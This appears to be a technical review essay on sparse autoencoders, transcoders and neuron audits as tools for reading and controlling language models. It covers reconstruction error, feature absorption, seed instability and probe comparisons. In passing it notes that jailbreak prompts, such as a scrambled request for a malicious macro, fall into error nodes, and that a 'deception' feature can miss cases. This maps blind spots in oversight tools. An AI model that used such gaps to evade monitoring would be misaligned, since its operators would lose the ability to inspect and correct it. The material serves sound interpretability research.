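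SAE errors in GPT-2 probably aren't much worse than other realistic changes of the same size. They are still worse than the same amount of unstructured noise, so the 35% or less of the variance that Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries miss may lie largely in directions that later layers respond to.

The effect of an error is also not proportional to its size. In GPT-2, small shifts in an activation barely changed the predictions, and the effect started to grow with distance only beyond this initial plateau. A small enough reconstruction error can therefore be harmless. Some SAEs, called end-to-end SAEs, are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activation itself. Lee and Heimersheim note that these typically have a large reconstruction error but change the predictions little. The SAEs may do this by sending information through the later layers along a different path, in which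 case the output would look right but the features would misdescribe how the model normally produces it.

### What the remainder consists of

If the reconstruction error were noise, nobody could predict it from the activation. Engels and colleagues tested this on three open models: Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through each model and discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage, because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit linear predictions of the error and the rest to test them. They repeated this for 329 publicly available SAEs.

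A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of an SAE's error, which measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation on a given token. It did much worse in the first few layers and the last few. The whole error, including its direction, was harder to predict. The best linear function explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, and less for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features.

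When a linear function of the activation can predict the SAE's error, the simplest explanation is that the SAE failed to use a feature. In the made-up example with directions A to D, the SAE left out half a unit of C. That amount is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates with fixed weights, C · x = 0.8 × 3.4 − 0.6 × 3.7 = 0.5, so a linear function can restore it.

Engels and colleagues found that the linear prediction does more than correct for shrinkage. The reconstructions from Gemma's SAEs were about 10% too short. If the prediction only stretched them back to full length, its cosine similarity with the activation (a measure of how closely two directions agree) would be near 1, but it was about 0.5.

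These results let them split the error into two parts:

x − x̂ = Mx + n

Here M is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation. Mx is the linear error, and n, everything M can't predict, is the nonlinear error. They then divided the linear error into two parts. One part shrinks as the dictionary grows, which they attribute to missing features that a larger dictionary would learn. Judging from the trend, they expect the other part to remain even in very large dictionaries. The linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size for a typical SAE with 16,000 features, about 60 of them active at a time, on layer 20 of the larger Gemma model.

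The nonlinear error is the bigger problem for anyone hoping that larger dictionaries will eventually capture everything. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, increasing dictionary size while keeping the number of active features fixed reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. In other layers the nonlinear error fell slightly, but there were too few SAEs to be very confident in the trend. The constant error resembles the floor in the GPT-4 scaling curve, and Engels and colleagues set out partly to explain that floor.

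They tried several ways to find out whether the nonlinear error hides more features:

- If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, a linear function of the activation should predict its squared length. This worked almost perfectly for the activations themselves and fairly well for the linear error, but noticeably worse for the nonlinear error.
- They trained a new SAE on each part. The one for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear error. Its features were also about five percentage points harder to predict from a written description.
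- They kept the SAE's feature directions but used a more powerful search to choose which to activate. This cut the total error by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause.

The differences are consistent but small, and an SAE could still extract something from the nonlinear error. The evidence suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear error, though it may still contain some.

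Leaving out the nonlinear part of the reconstruction error makes the model's predictions worse, whatever that part consists of. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to how much of the activation that part restored. But anything that brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation should tend to help, so this result doesn't show that later layers use anything meaningful in the nonlinear error.

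The nonlinear error may arise because the model represents some things in ways that a sum of separate directions can't capture. Engels and colleagues mention earlier findings that language models represent some information as a position around a circle, which a flat list of on-or-off features describes awkwardly. Alternatively, the SAE may create the error by turning features on and off in ways that don't match the model. The SAE's own output predicts about half of the nonlinear error, which seems to support the second explanation, but some correlation is inevitable because the error is calculated partly from that output. SAEs on the previous layer's outputs predict a further 4% to 14%.

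Whether the nonlinear error comes from the SAE or from the model matters for control. If the SAE creates it, a better tool could remove it, and people could read more of the model than the scores suggest. If it reflects how the model represents things, dictionaries of single directions will keep missing it, however large they are.

### Dictionaries for a single subject

The absent features are a more practical problem, because a general dictionary uses most of its capacity for whatever is common in general text. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text, using about 195,000 exam questions and other questions and answers. At layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, these SAEs consistently explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Google's general-purpose ones, and the models also predicted text better when running on the medical SAEs' reconstructions.

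The medical SAE's features were also more useful. They included features for infectious mononucleosis, loss of taste and injuries to the femur. On the same kind of text, the general SAE had features for the word "often", for "a" and "an", and for forms of the verb "get". O'Neill and colleagues picked these examples, but the medical SAE also did better in automated scoring of a larger set of features.

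The medical SAE's remaining error was smaller and more nonlinear, which fits the idea that the extra capacity went to features that had been missing and that other errors were harder to remove. O'Neill and colleagues also conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires. Their measurements don't establish this, because some of the activation was still missing and a linear test can't show whether the missing part matters to a doctor. The gain may also be partly due to the similarity of the texts. About 183,000 of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance exams, and an SAE for hospital notes would have to handle much more variety.

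An SAE's training text also affects whether it captures features that matter for safety. O'Neill and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on ordinary web text missed the refusal features that SAEs trained on chat conversations captured. An operator would want to control a model's refusals, and the SAEs trained on web text would have been little help.

No single way to specialise a dictionary is best. *Domain-specific SAEs* compares training an SAE directly on a subject, fine-tuning a general one, and adding a second SAE to find what the general one missed. The first two preserved the model's predictions best. The add-on found rarer features that were less like those already in the general dictionary, and human raters who didn't know where the features came from rated them higher in quality. An operator who wants new features for controlling the model might therefore prefer the add-on,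 despite its worse reconstruction score.

All of these methods require people to choose the subject in advance. This works well for a medical assistant, but less well for a safety team trying to find out what a general model might do, because the team may not know which subjects to cover.

### From one layer to a whole computation

An SAE reconstructs a model's activations at one layer. To explain how the model arrives at an answer, researchers need to follow features from layer to layer, and small errors at each step can compound. If each of 17 layers independently preserved 95% of what mattered, about 42% would remain at the end.

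In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to replace much more of the model at once, using a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and every later one.

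Researchers trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model, with up to 10 million features, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, with up to 30 million. They then built a replacement model by substituting the transcoders' reconstruction for the output of every feed-forward block and leaving the attention layers, which move information between tokens, unchanged.

For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than one on ordinary text because Ameisen and colleagues filtered out trivial predictions, using only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. However, work by Kervadec and colleagues suggests that matching the most likely token is less demanding than matching all the probabilities. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it covers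 only the feed-forward part of the computation.

### What the error nodes hide

A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time isn't a safe basis for explaining it. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore recorded the reconstruction error, the part the features miss, at every layer and token and added it back as a fixed quantity. They also froze the attention patterns. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features work the same way as the model.

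They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and the output. For example, they gave a model an invented organisation's name and the first letter of its acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" led to features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and these led to a feature for writing "DAG".

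The missing parts appear in the graph as error nodes. They influence later features but have no inputs, so a researcher can't trace influence back past them. One score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. In one example graph it was 61%. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, it fell to 37%, even though a more lenient score, which also counts partial explanations, barely changed (0.80 against 0.78). With separate transcoders, it takes more steps to get from the prompt to the output, and each step is another chance to reach an error node.

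People then read only part of the graph. A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. In another acronym example, the pruned graph had 55 nodes and a lenient score of 0.70, and keeping 236 nodes would have raised the score to 0.87. People therefore leave out some computation that the features captured because it would take too long to understand.

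Error nodes can also cluster on unusual text. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, disguised by scrambled letters and capitals, to write a malicious office macro. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal came from. They suggest that the prompt was too unlike the transcoder's training text. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often deliberately unusual, so average scores on ordinary text may overstate coverage of the prompts that matter most to a safety team.

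Other gaps don't show up as error nodes. Because the method freezes the attention patterns, it can't explain why the model moved information from one place to another. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" because of a feature that fires after the letter "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified B as correct, because that step happened through attention. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made the graphs essentially useless.

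The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, though a feature's inactivity can help explain an output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress other features that represent being unable to answer. To explain why the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to know why those "unable to answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues could find such features by comparing prompts about real and made-up people, but they first had to suspect this kind of mechanism.

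Other groups can now test these methods more easily. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes open versions of attribution graphs for several small models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. But success on small open models wouldn't show that the method covers as much of a frontier model.

The most useful test for control is whether the features predict what happens when someone changes the model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of making the same changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew with each layer, especially in the size of the effects, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones. Within individual graphs, the estimated influence of one feature on another still matched the effect of removing the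 first feature from the original model fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. An operator could therefore use a graph to choose which feature to change, but would have to make the change in the original model to find out how strong the effect is.

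## Whether the recovered features are stable, nameable units

An operator who adjusts a feature labelled "flattery" to control a model assumes that the feature activates whenever the model represents flattery, and that it represents only flattery. Reconstruction scores do not test either assumption.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a concept that could be one feature appears as several narrower ones, usually because the dictionary is large. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for a feature that fires on words starting with L in one of Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They found two, one for lowercase "l" and one for capital "L". Adjusting only the first would affect "lemon" but not "London". This isn't a serious problem, because both features are easy to find and the operator can adjust them together.

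Absorption, in which a narrow feature replaces a general one on some inputs, is harder to notice. Another SAE for the same model had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell it. A second feature, for the word "short" in its various forms, fired instead. Its direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly as the general feature normally did, so it supplied a similar amount of that information. Switching it off badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off had little effect.

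The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" contains one unit of each. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction has to switch on both, at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the "short" feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can rebuild the activation by itself, at a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the loss is lower, so training favours the combined direction. In a toy model with four known features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one fired only in the presence of another.

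Clamping the "starts with S" feature to zero then has no effect on "short", because the feature is already at zero there and the unit of S-information stays in the activation. Clamping it to 5 does have an effect, but it adds five units to the one already there, so "short" ends up with six while other S-words get five. Turning down the "short" feature removes spelling information along with the word's meaning. A feature labelled "deception" could likewise stay at zero for one kind of fraud, and an operator who had clamped it to zero would wrongly believe they had suppressed all deception.

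Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only cases in which the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly takes its place, so the true rate is probably higher.

### Why a larger dictionary isn't simply a better one

If every model had one correct list of features, splitting and absorption might be faults that better training would remove. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find such a list. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller parts).

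Stitching tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete by moving features into it from a larger one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature added information the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice, so the new feature has to replace an old one. Testing every combination would take too long, so the method uses the similarity between feature directions to predict which kind each feature is. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were considerably worse wherever that phrase occurred.

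The remaining features mostly represented similar information to those in the smaller dictionary, but some resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Six features, three for colours and three for shapes, can describe any combination, such as a blue square, but each description uses two features. With nine features, one for each combination, each description uses only one. A large enough dictionary can therefore replace "blue" with "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", which lowers the penalty without adding any information. An operator who wants to increase blueness in general then has no single feature to adjust.

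They looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE. It approximated each of 49,152 directions with about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Turning up the Einstein feature may therefore also push the model towards German topics. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features probably contain something that isn't in their parts.

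Leask and colleagues studied two small models and didn't test very large dictionaries. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task, and they don't conclude that SAEs are useless.

### What changes with the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If SAEs found the model's own features, changing the seed should make little difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training SAEs with different seeds on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and matching their features as well as possible. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features. In Pythia 160M, a small research model, SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42%. About 35% of the features in any one of nine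 SAEs had no match in the other eight.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 with 96 seeds and found that most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used three seeds on an even smaller Pythia model. The reported shares of recurring features differ greatly, partly because the studies used different criteria.

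| Study | Model and dictionary size | What a feature needs in order to count as recurring | Share that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | The same match in one other SAE by both encoder and decoder weights | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,000 | The same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,000 | A similar direction in at least 95% of the other SAEs | 52% |
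| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,000 | A similar direction in both other SAEs | 64% |

The stability of the features also depends on the SAE's settings. Lim and colleagues' 64% figure is for SAEs with 64 active features per token. With 256 active features, the figure fell to 3%, in a model whose activations have only 512 dimensions. SAEs trained with the older ReLU penalty learn much more stable features. In GPT-2, 81% of their features recurred in almost every run, but these SAEs explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about the same number of active features).

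This instability may matter little to an operator, because changing the seed doesn't change the language model, and a feature that appears in only one SAE could still be a good way to control the model. Unstable features also seem to have less effect. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them from the reconstruction hurt the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. Descriptions of unstable features tended to mention word fragments or punctuation, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings.

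Paulo and Belrose found that many features in one SAE with no match in the other still had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in the other SAE did something unrelated. A safety team that reads only one dictionary will miss features that would have appeared in another run, which matters more if the team treats that dictionary as a complete list.

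Some remedies appeared in 2026. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was much more stable than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. Selecting for recurrence could still discard features a safety team needs, because unstable features fire less than half as often as stable ones and might include one that represents a rare danger. Lim and colleagues showed that researchers can identify most of the stable features using measurements from a single training run. Given a stable feature and an unstable one, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The most informative measurement was how close a feature's direction lies to its neighbours in the dictionary. Features with close neighbours recurred more than isolated ones, the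 opposite of what the team had expected.

### Features with more than one dimension

Unstable features rarely reappear individually from one run to the next, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. They also recovered the plane, but the features within it matched across runs only about a quarter of the time. Real models may also have regions that an SAE can divide up in many equally good ways.

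Days of the week are the standard example of such a region. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) reports that language models represent weekdays and months on circles and use those circles in their computation. If Monday is at 0°, each later day is another 51.4° around the circle. Locating a day takes two numbers, its horizontal and vertical positions. The horizontal position alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, because they are equally far from Monday on opposite sides.

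Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a curved shape like this. A small group of features can together span the whole shape, or many features can tile it, each covering a small part.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out when tiling is unavoidable. Suppose a concept varies continuously in d dimensions and has size t, and the SAE may use only k features at a time to represent it, where k is less than d. To keep the error below ε, the number N of features it needs satisfies

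N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle with one active feature, d is 2 and k is 1, so the exponent is 1 and ten times the accuracy takes about ten times as many features. If strengths can be negative, as the theorem allows, 16 evenly spaced directions bring every point on the circle within 10% of its radius, and getting within 1% takes 158. In three dimensions, ten times the accuracy would take a hundred times as many. Once the SAE can use as many features as the concept has dimensions, the problem disappears, and two features describe the circle exactly.

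Seven weekdays are only seven points, so seven features would be enough, one for each day. This still splits the concept, but into features people can read. An SAE that allows 64 active features per token can also, in principle, use two of them for the weekday. The theorem applies when other concepts leave too few active features for this, a case Dalili and Mahdavi tested on artificial activations. When they reduced the number of active features from 64 to 32, the number of directions spread across a 16-dimensional concept rose from about 32 to 647. Four-dimensional concepts still used about eight.

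The sparsity penalty also encourages splitting when enough active features are available. As with "short", a point midway between two perpendicular directions incurs a penalty of 2 when described with both directions, but only √2 when described with a single diagonal feature. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such a diagonal feature always lowers the average loss when the penalty is small enough. Their proof covers SAEs trained with this penalty, and they say it doesn't show that TopK SAEs must fragment.

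Months arranged in a circle are hard to control by turning one feature up or down, even when the SAE finds the right plane. Moving January to February takes exactly the opposite push from moving July to August, so no fixed direction moves every month forward by one. An operator would have to rotate the activation within the plane, which means first reading which month it represents.

Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is an SAE whose units are small groups of directions, with six to a group in their GPT-2 version. For each token, it selects 20 groups and can use every direction in them freely. On the first-letter task, the main features failed completely and another took over in 8.7% of cases, compared with 21.4% for the best conventional SAE. The groups also kept related concepts together. For example, a simple classifier could often identify the day from the one group that best detected weekdays.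 Across ten such families of concepts, its accuracy was 86%, compared with 69% for the best conventional SAE with the same number of directions.

This improvement came with about three times as much damage to the model's predictions, as loss recovered fell from 99.6% for a TopK SAE to 98.7%. Automated descriptions also fitted the groups less well, scoring 83% compared with 86% to 88% for conventional features. A group that covers days, months, years and seasons may follow the model's own organisation more closely, but it is harder to describe in a phrase.

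### How descriptions are scored

Language models write and test most descriptions of features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual tests. Simulation scores a description by the correlation between the feature's predicted and actual activation strengths, but it takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use simpler tasks. In detection, the model picks out the passages in which the feature fires. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether the feature fires on those tokens.

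These scores can easily miss absorption. Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 100 passages where the feature fired and 100 where it didn't. If researchers choose the second group at random, few of those passages will contain the word "short", so wrongly predicting that the feature fires on that word barely lowers the score of the label "starts with S".

Heap and colleagues asked whether a high score at least shows that a feature reflects something the model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights, which can't do anything useful with language. In many settings, the feature descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at larger sizes.

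Features from a random network can score well because the network still turns each token into its own consistent pattern of numbers. An SAE can find the pattern for the word "the", and a description saying that the feature fires on "the" will be correct. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random pattern every time it appeared, scores fell to near chance. Features from random models also stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

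The result shows that an accurate description of a feature may cover only the text the model reads, not what the model does with it. It doesn't show that descriptions of trained models' features are wrong. Recurrence across seeds is a better check here. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell sharply when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, although the descriptions could still score highly.

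Features that recur could still be wrong, and nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check them against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. That is far worse than results from toy models with a handful of independent features suggest, though real activations may be easier or harder than any artificial set.

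### Labelled examples against SAE features

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect. An obvious alternative detector is a linear probe, a direction learned from labelled examples. To train one, researchers collect activations from texts that have a property and texts that don't, then fit the weights that best separate the two groups.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers trained on SAE features with methods that used the raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained the SAE classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose strengths differed most between the two classes. They then asked whether adding SAEs to the options would help a practitioner who tries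 every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data.

With plenty of data, this practitioner chose the SAE on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option made the average result slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues also found no meaningful improvement with few examples or very unequal classes, where they had expected SAEs to do better because starting from ready-made concepts should leave less to learn. SAE classifiers also did worse than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts.

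A feature's label can be broader than what the feature detects. On a task about mentions of living rooms, a feature with that description scored 0.99 in English, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it didn't fire at all on the French phrase. Suppressing this feature to stop a model discussing living rooms would therefore have left French conversations unchanged. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet worked across languages, but an operator can't assume that others do.

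Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

In these comparisons, the dictionary often has no feature, or small set of features, that tracks the concept as well as a probe does. The results are more encouraging for control, because a single direction in the activation was enough for the probes to pick out the information. Operators can therefore use labelled examples to find concepts that the dictionary has missed or split up. They would still have to check that pushing along the direction changes behaviour, since a probe may have learned something that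 only accompanies the concept.

Kantamneni and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that favour SAEs. In a 2024 report by Bricken and others, SAE features slightly outperformed probes, and Gallifant and others found an advantage on safety-related tasks. Both studies gathered features from every token of a text instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the SAE's share of wins rose from 2% to 20%. When they also let the ordinary probe use every token, that share fell to 9%. They argue that the earlier advantages came largely from comparing SAEs with weak baselines, and that Bricken and others, who used a single dataset, may have happened to pick one that favoured SAEs.

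Probing may also be an unfair test. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give only a small advantage over learning a direction from examples. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels also allow that some future kind of SAE could be more useful than current ones.

The strongest case for a dictionary is that it can draw attention to something nobody thought to label. While examining a well-known dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed an SAE feature that fired on bad grammar and repeatedly conflicted with the official labels, often correctly. A majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels, and on those sentences the single feature was far more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels. The researchers later confirmed that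 an ordinary probe could have exposed the same errors, but the SAE feature prompted them to look.

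## Neuron audits and how legibility changes with model size

An SAE is a second network that researchers train to describe the model, and splitting, absorption and reconstruction error all come from adding it. Researchers can instead read the model's own neurons, which are the same whoever examines them and don't need to be reconstructed. Most gave up on this in about 2023 because they couldn't make sense of the neurons, but several studies revisited the approach in 2026.

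### What a neuron contributes

In most current language models, a neuron has two lists of input weights, g (the gate) and u, and one output vector, w. When an activation x reaches the neuron, it computes

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds h times w to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into something close to zero. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron is on, and the other factor mostly determines the sign. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, h is about −5.7. If g · x is −3 instead, h is only about 0.3.

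A feed-forward block's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add, so a full list of its neurons accounts for all of that output. The list doesn't cover the attention layers, which have no such neurons. A neuron's activation h can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push the residual stream along its output direction w or against it. Researchers call these two signs the neuron's poles and often describe them separately.

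Auditing neurons also takes fewer descriptions than auditing SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that Google's public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, the larger with 9 billion parameters, would need tens of millions of descriptions. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba about the size of the larger Gemma model, has 442,368 neurons.

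### Why researchers set neurons aside

OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, then scored the descriptions automatically. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) reports that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the team's most generous measure. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a human rater's scale, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

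*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron fired on all the texts that mentioned the described concept and on no others. The second changed the neuron's activity to see whether the model used the neuron to represent that concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

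OpenAI's researchers suggested that some neurons might represent many concepts at once, or a single concept that people have no word for. They also pointed out that their method looked only at what made a neuron fire. It would give the same description of a neuron that fires on full stops whether that neuron caused later layers to capitalise the next word or was used to count sentences.

### Small circuits made of neurons

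The case for neurons revived partly because earlier comparisons with SAEs had been unfair to them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", in which the verb has to agree with a noun further back. They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between the right and wrong verb forms, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activity. They scored each circuit as follows:

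faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with every neuron averaged) / (full model's score − score with every neuron averaged)

The score measures how strongly the model prefers the right verb form, so a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. About 200 of the model's almost 460,000 neurons came close to that. Circuits made of SAE features needed about as many units.

Earlier work usually measured the output of the feed-forward block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Measuring each neuron before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap with SAEs.

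The two hundred neurons produce this behaviour only with the attention layers running as normal, and the test covers a single choice between two words. Arora and colleagues also asked the model a harder question, the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and turning down the Texas group made the model name another state's capital. The groups leave out the other 234 neurons, and the team acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

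### The audits of late 2026

Arora and colleagues showed that some neurons make sense on some tasks. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nearly all neurons do. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The model has roughly 3.3 million poles, so about 65,000 to 130,000 of them are still not understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

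The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to do several unrelated jobs expanded from a single starting point during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Similarly, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats.

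Cammarata warns that the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations, and on choices such as whether the same idiom in two languages is one thing or two. Considering only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. Errors in the tools can lower this share. One tool listed several unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata included a single number mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and he advises against relying on it.

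*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, followed in November with more detailed tests. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer has many small feed-forward networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations.

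They then traced which other components drove each neuron and which used its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were polysemantic, and rare modes also appeared, such as a tornado mode in a neuron mostly related to Colorado.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the team tested in several ways:

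- Given a description, another model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternatives were random passages.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's activity token by token. Putting these guesses in place of the missing neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored.
- Using the descriptions, a model wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

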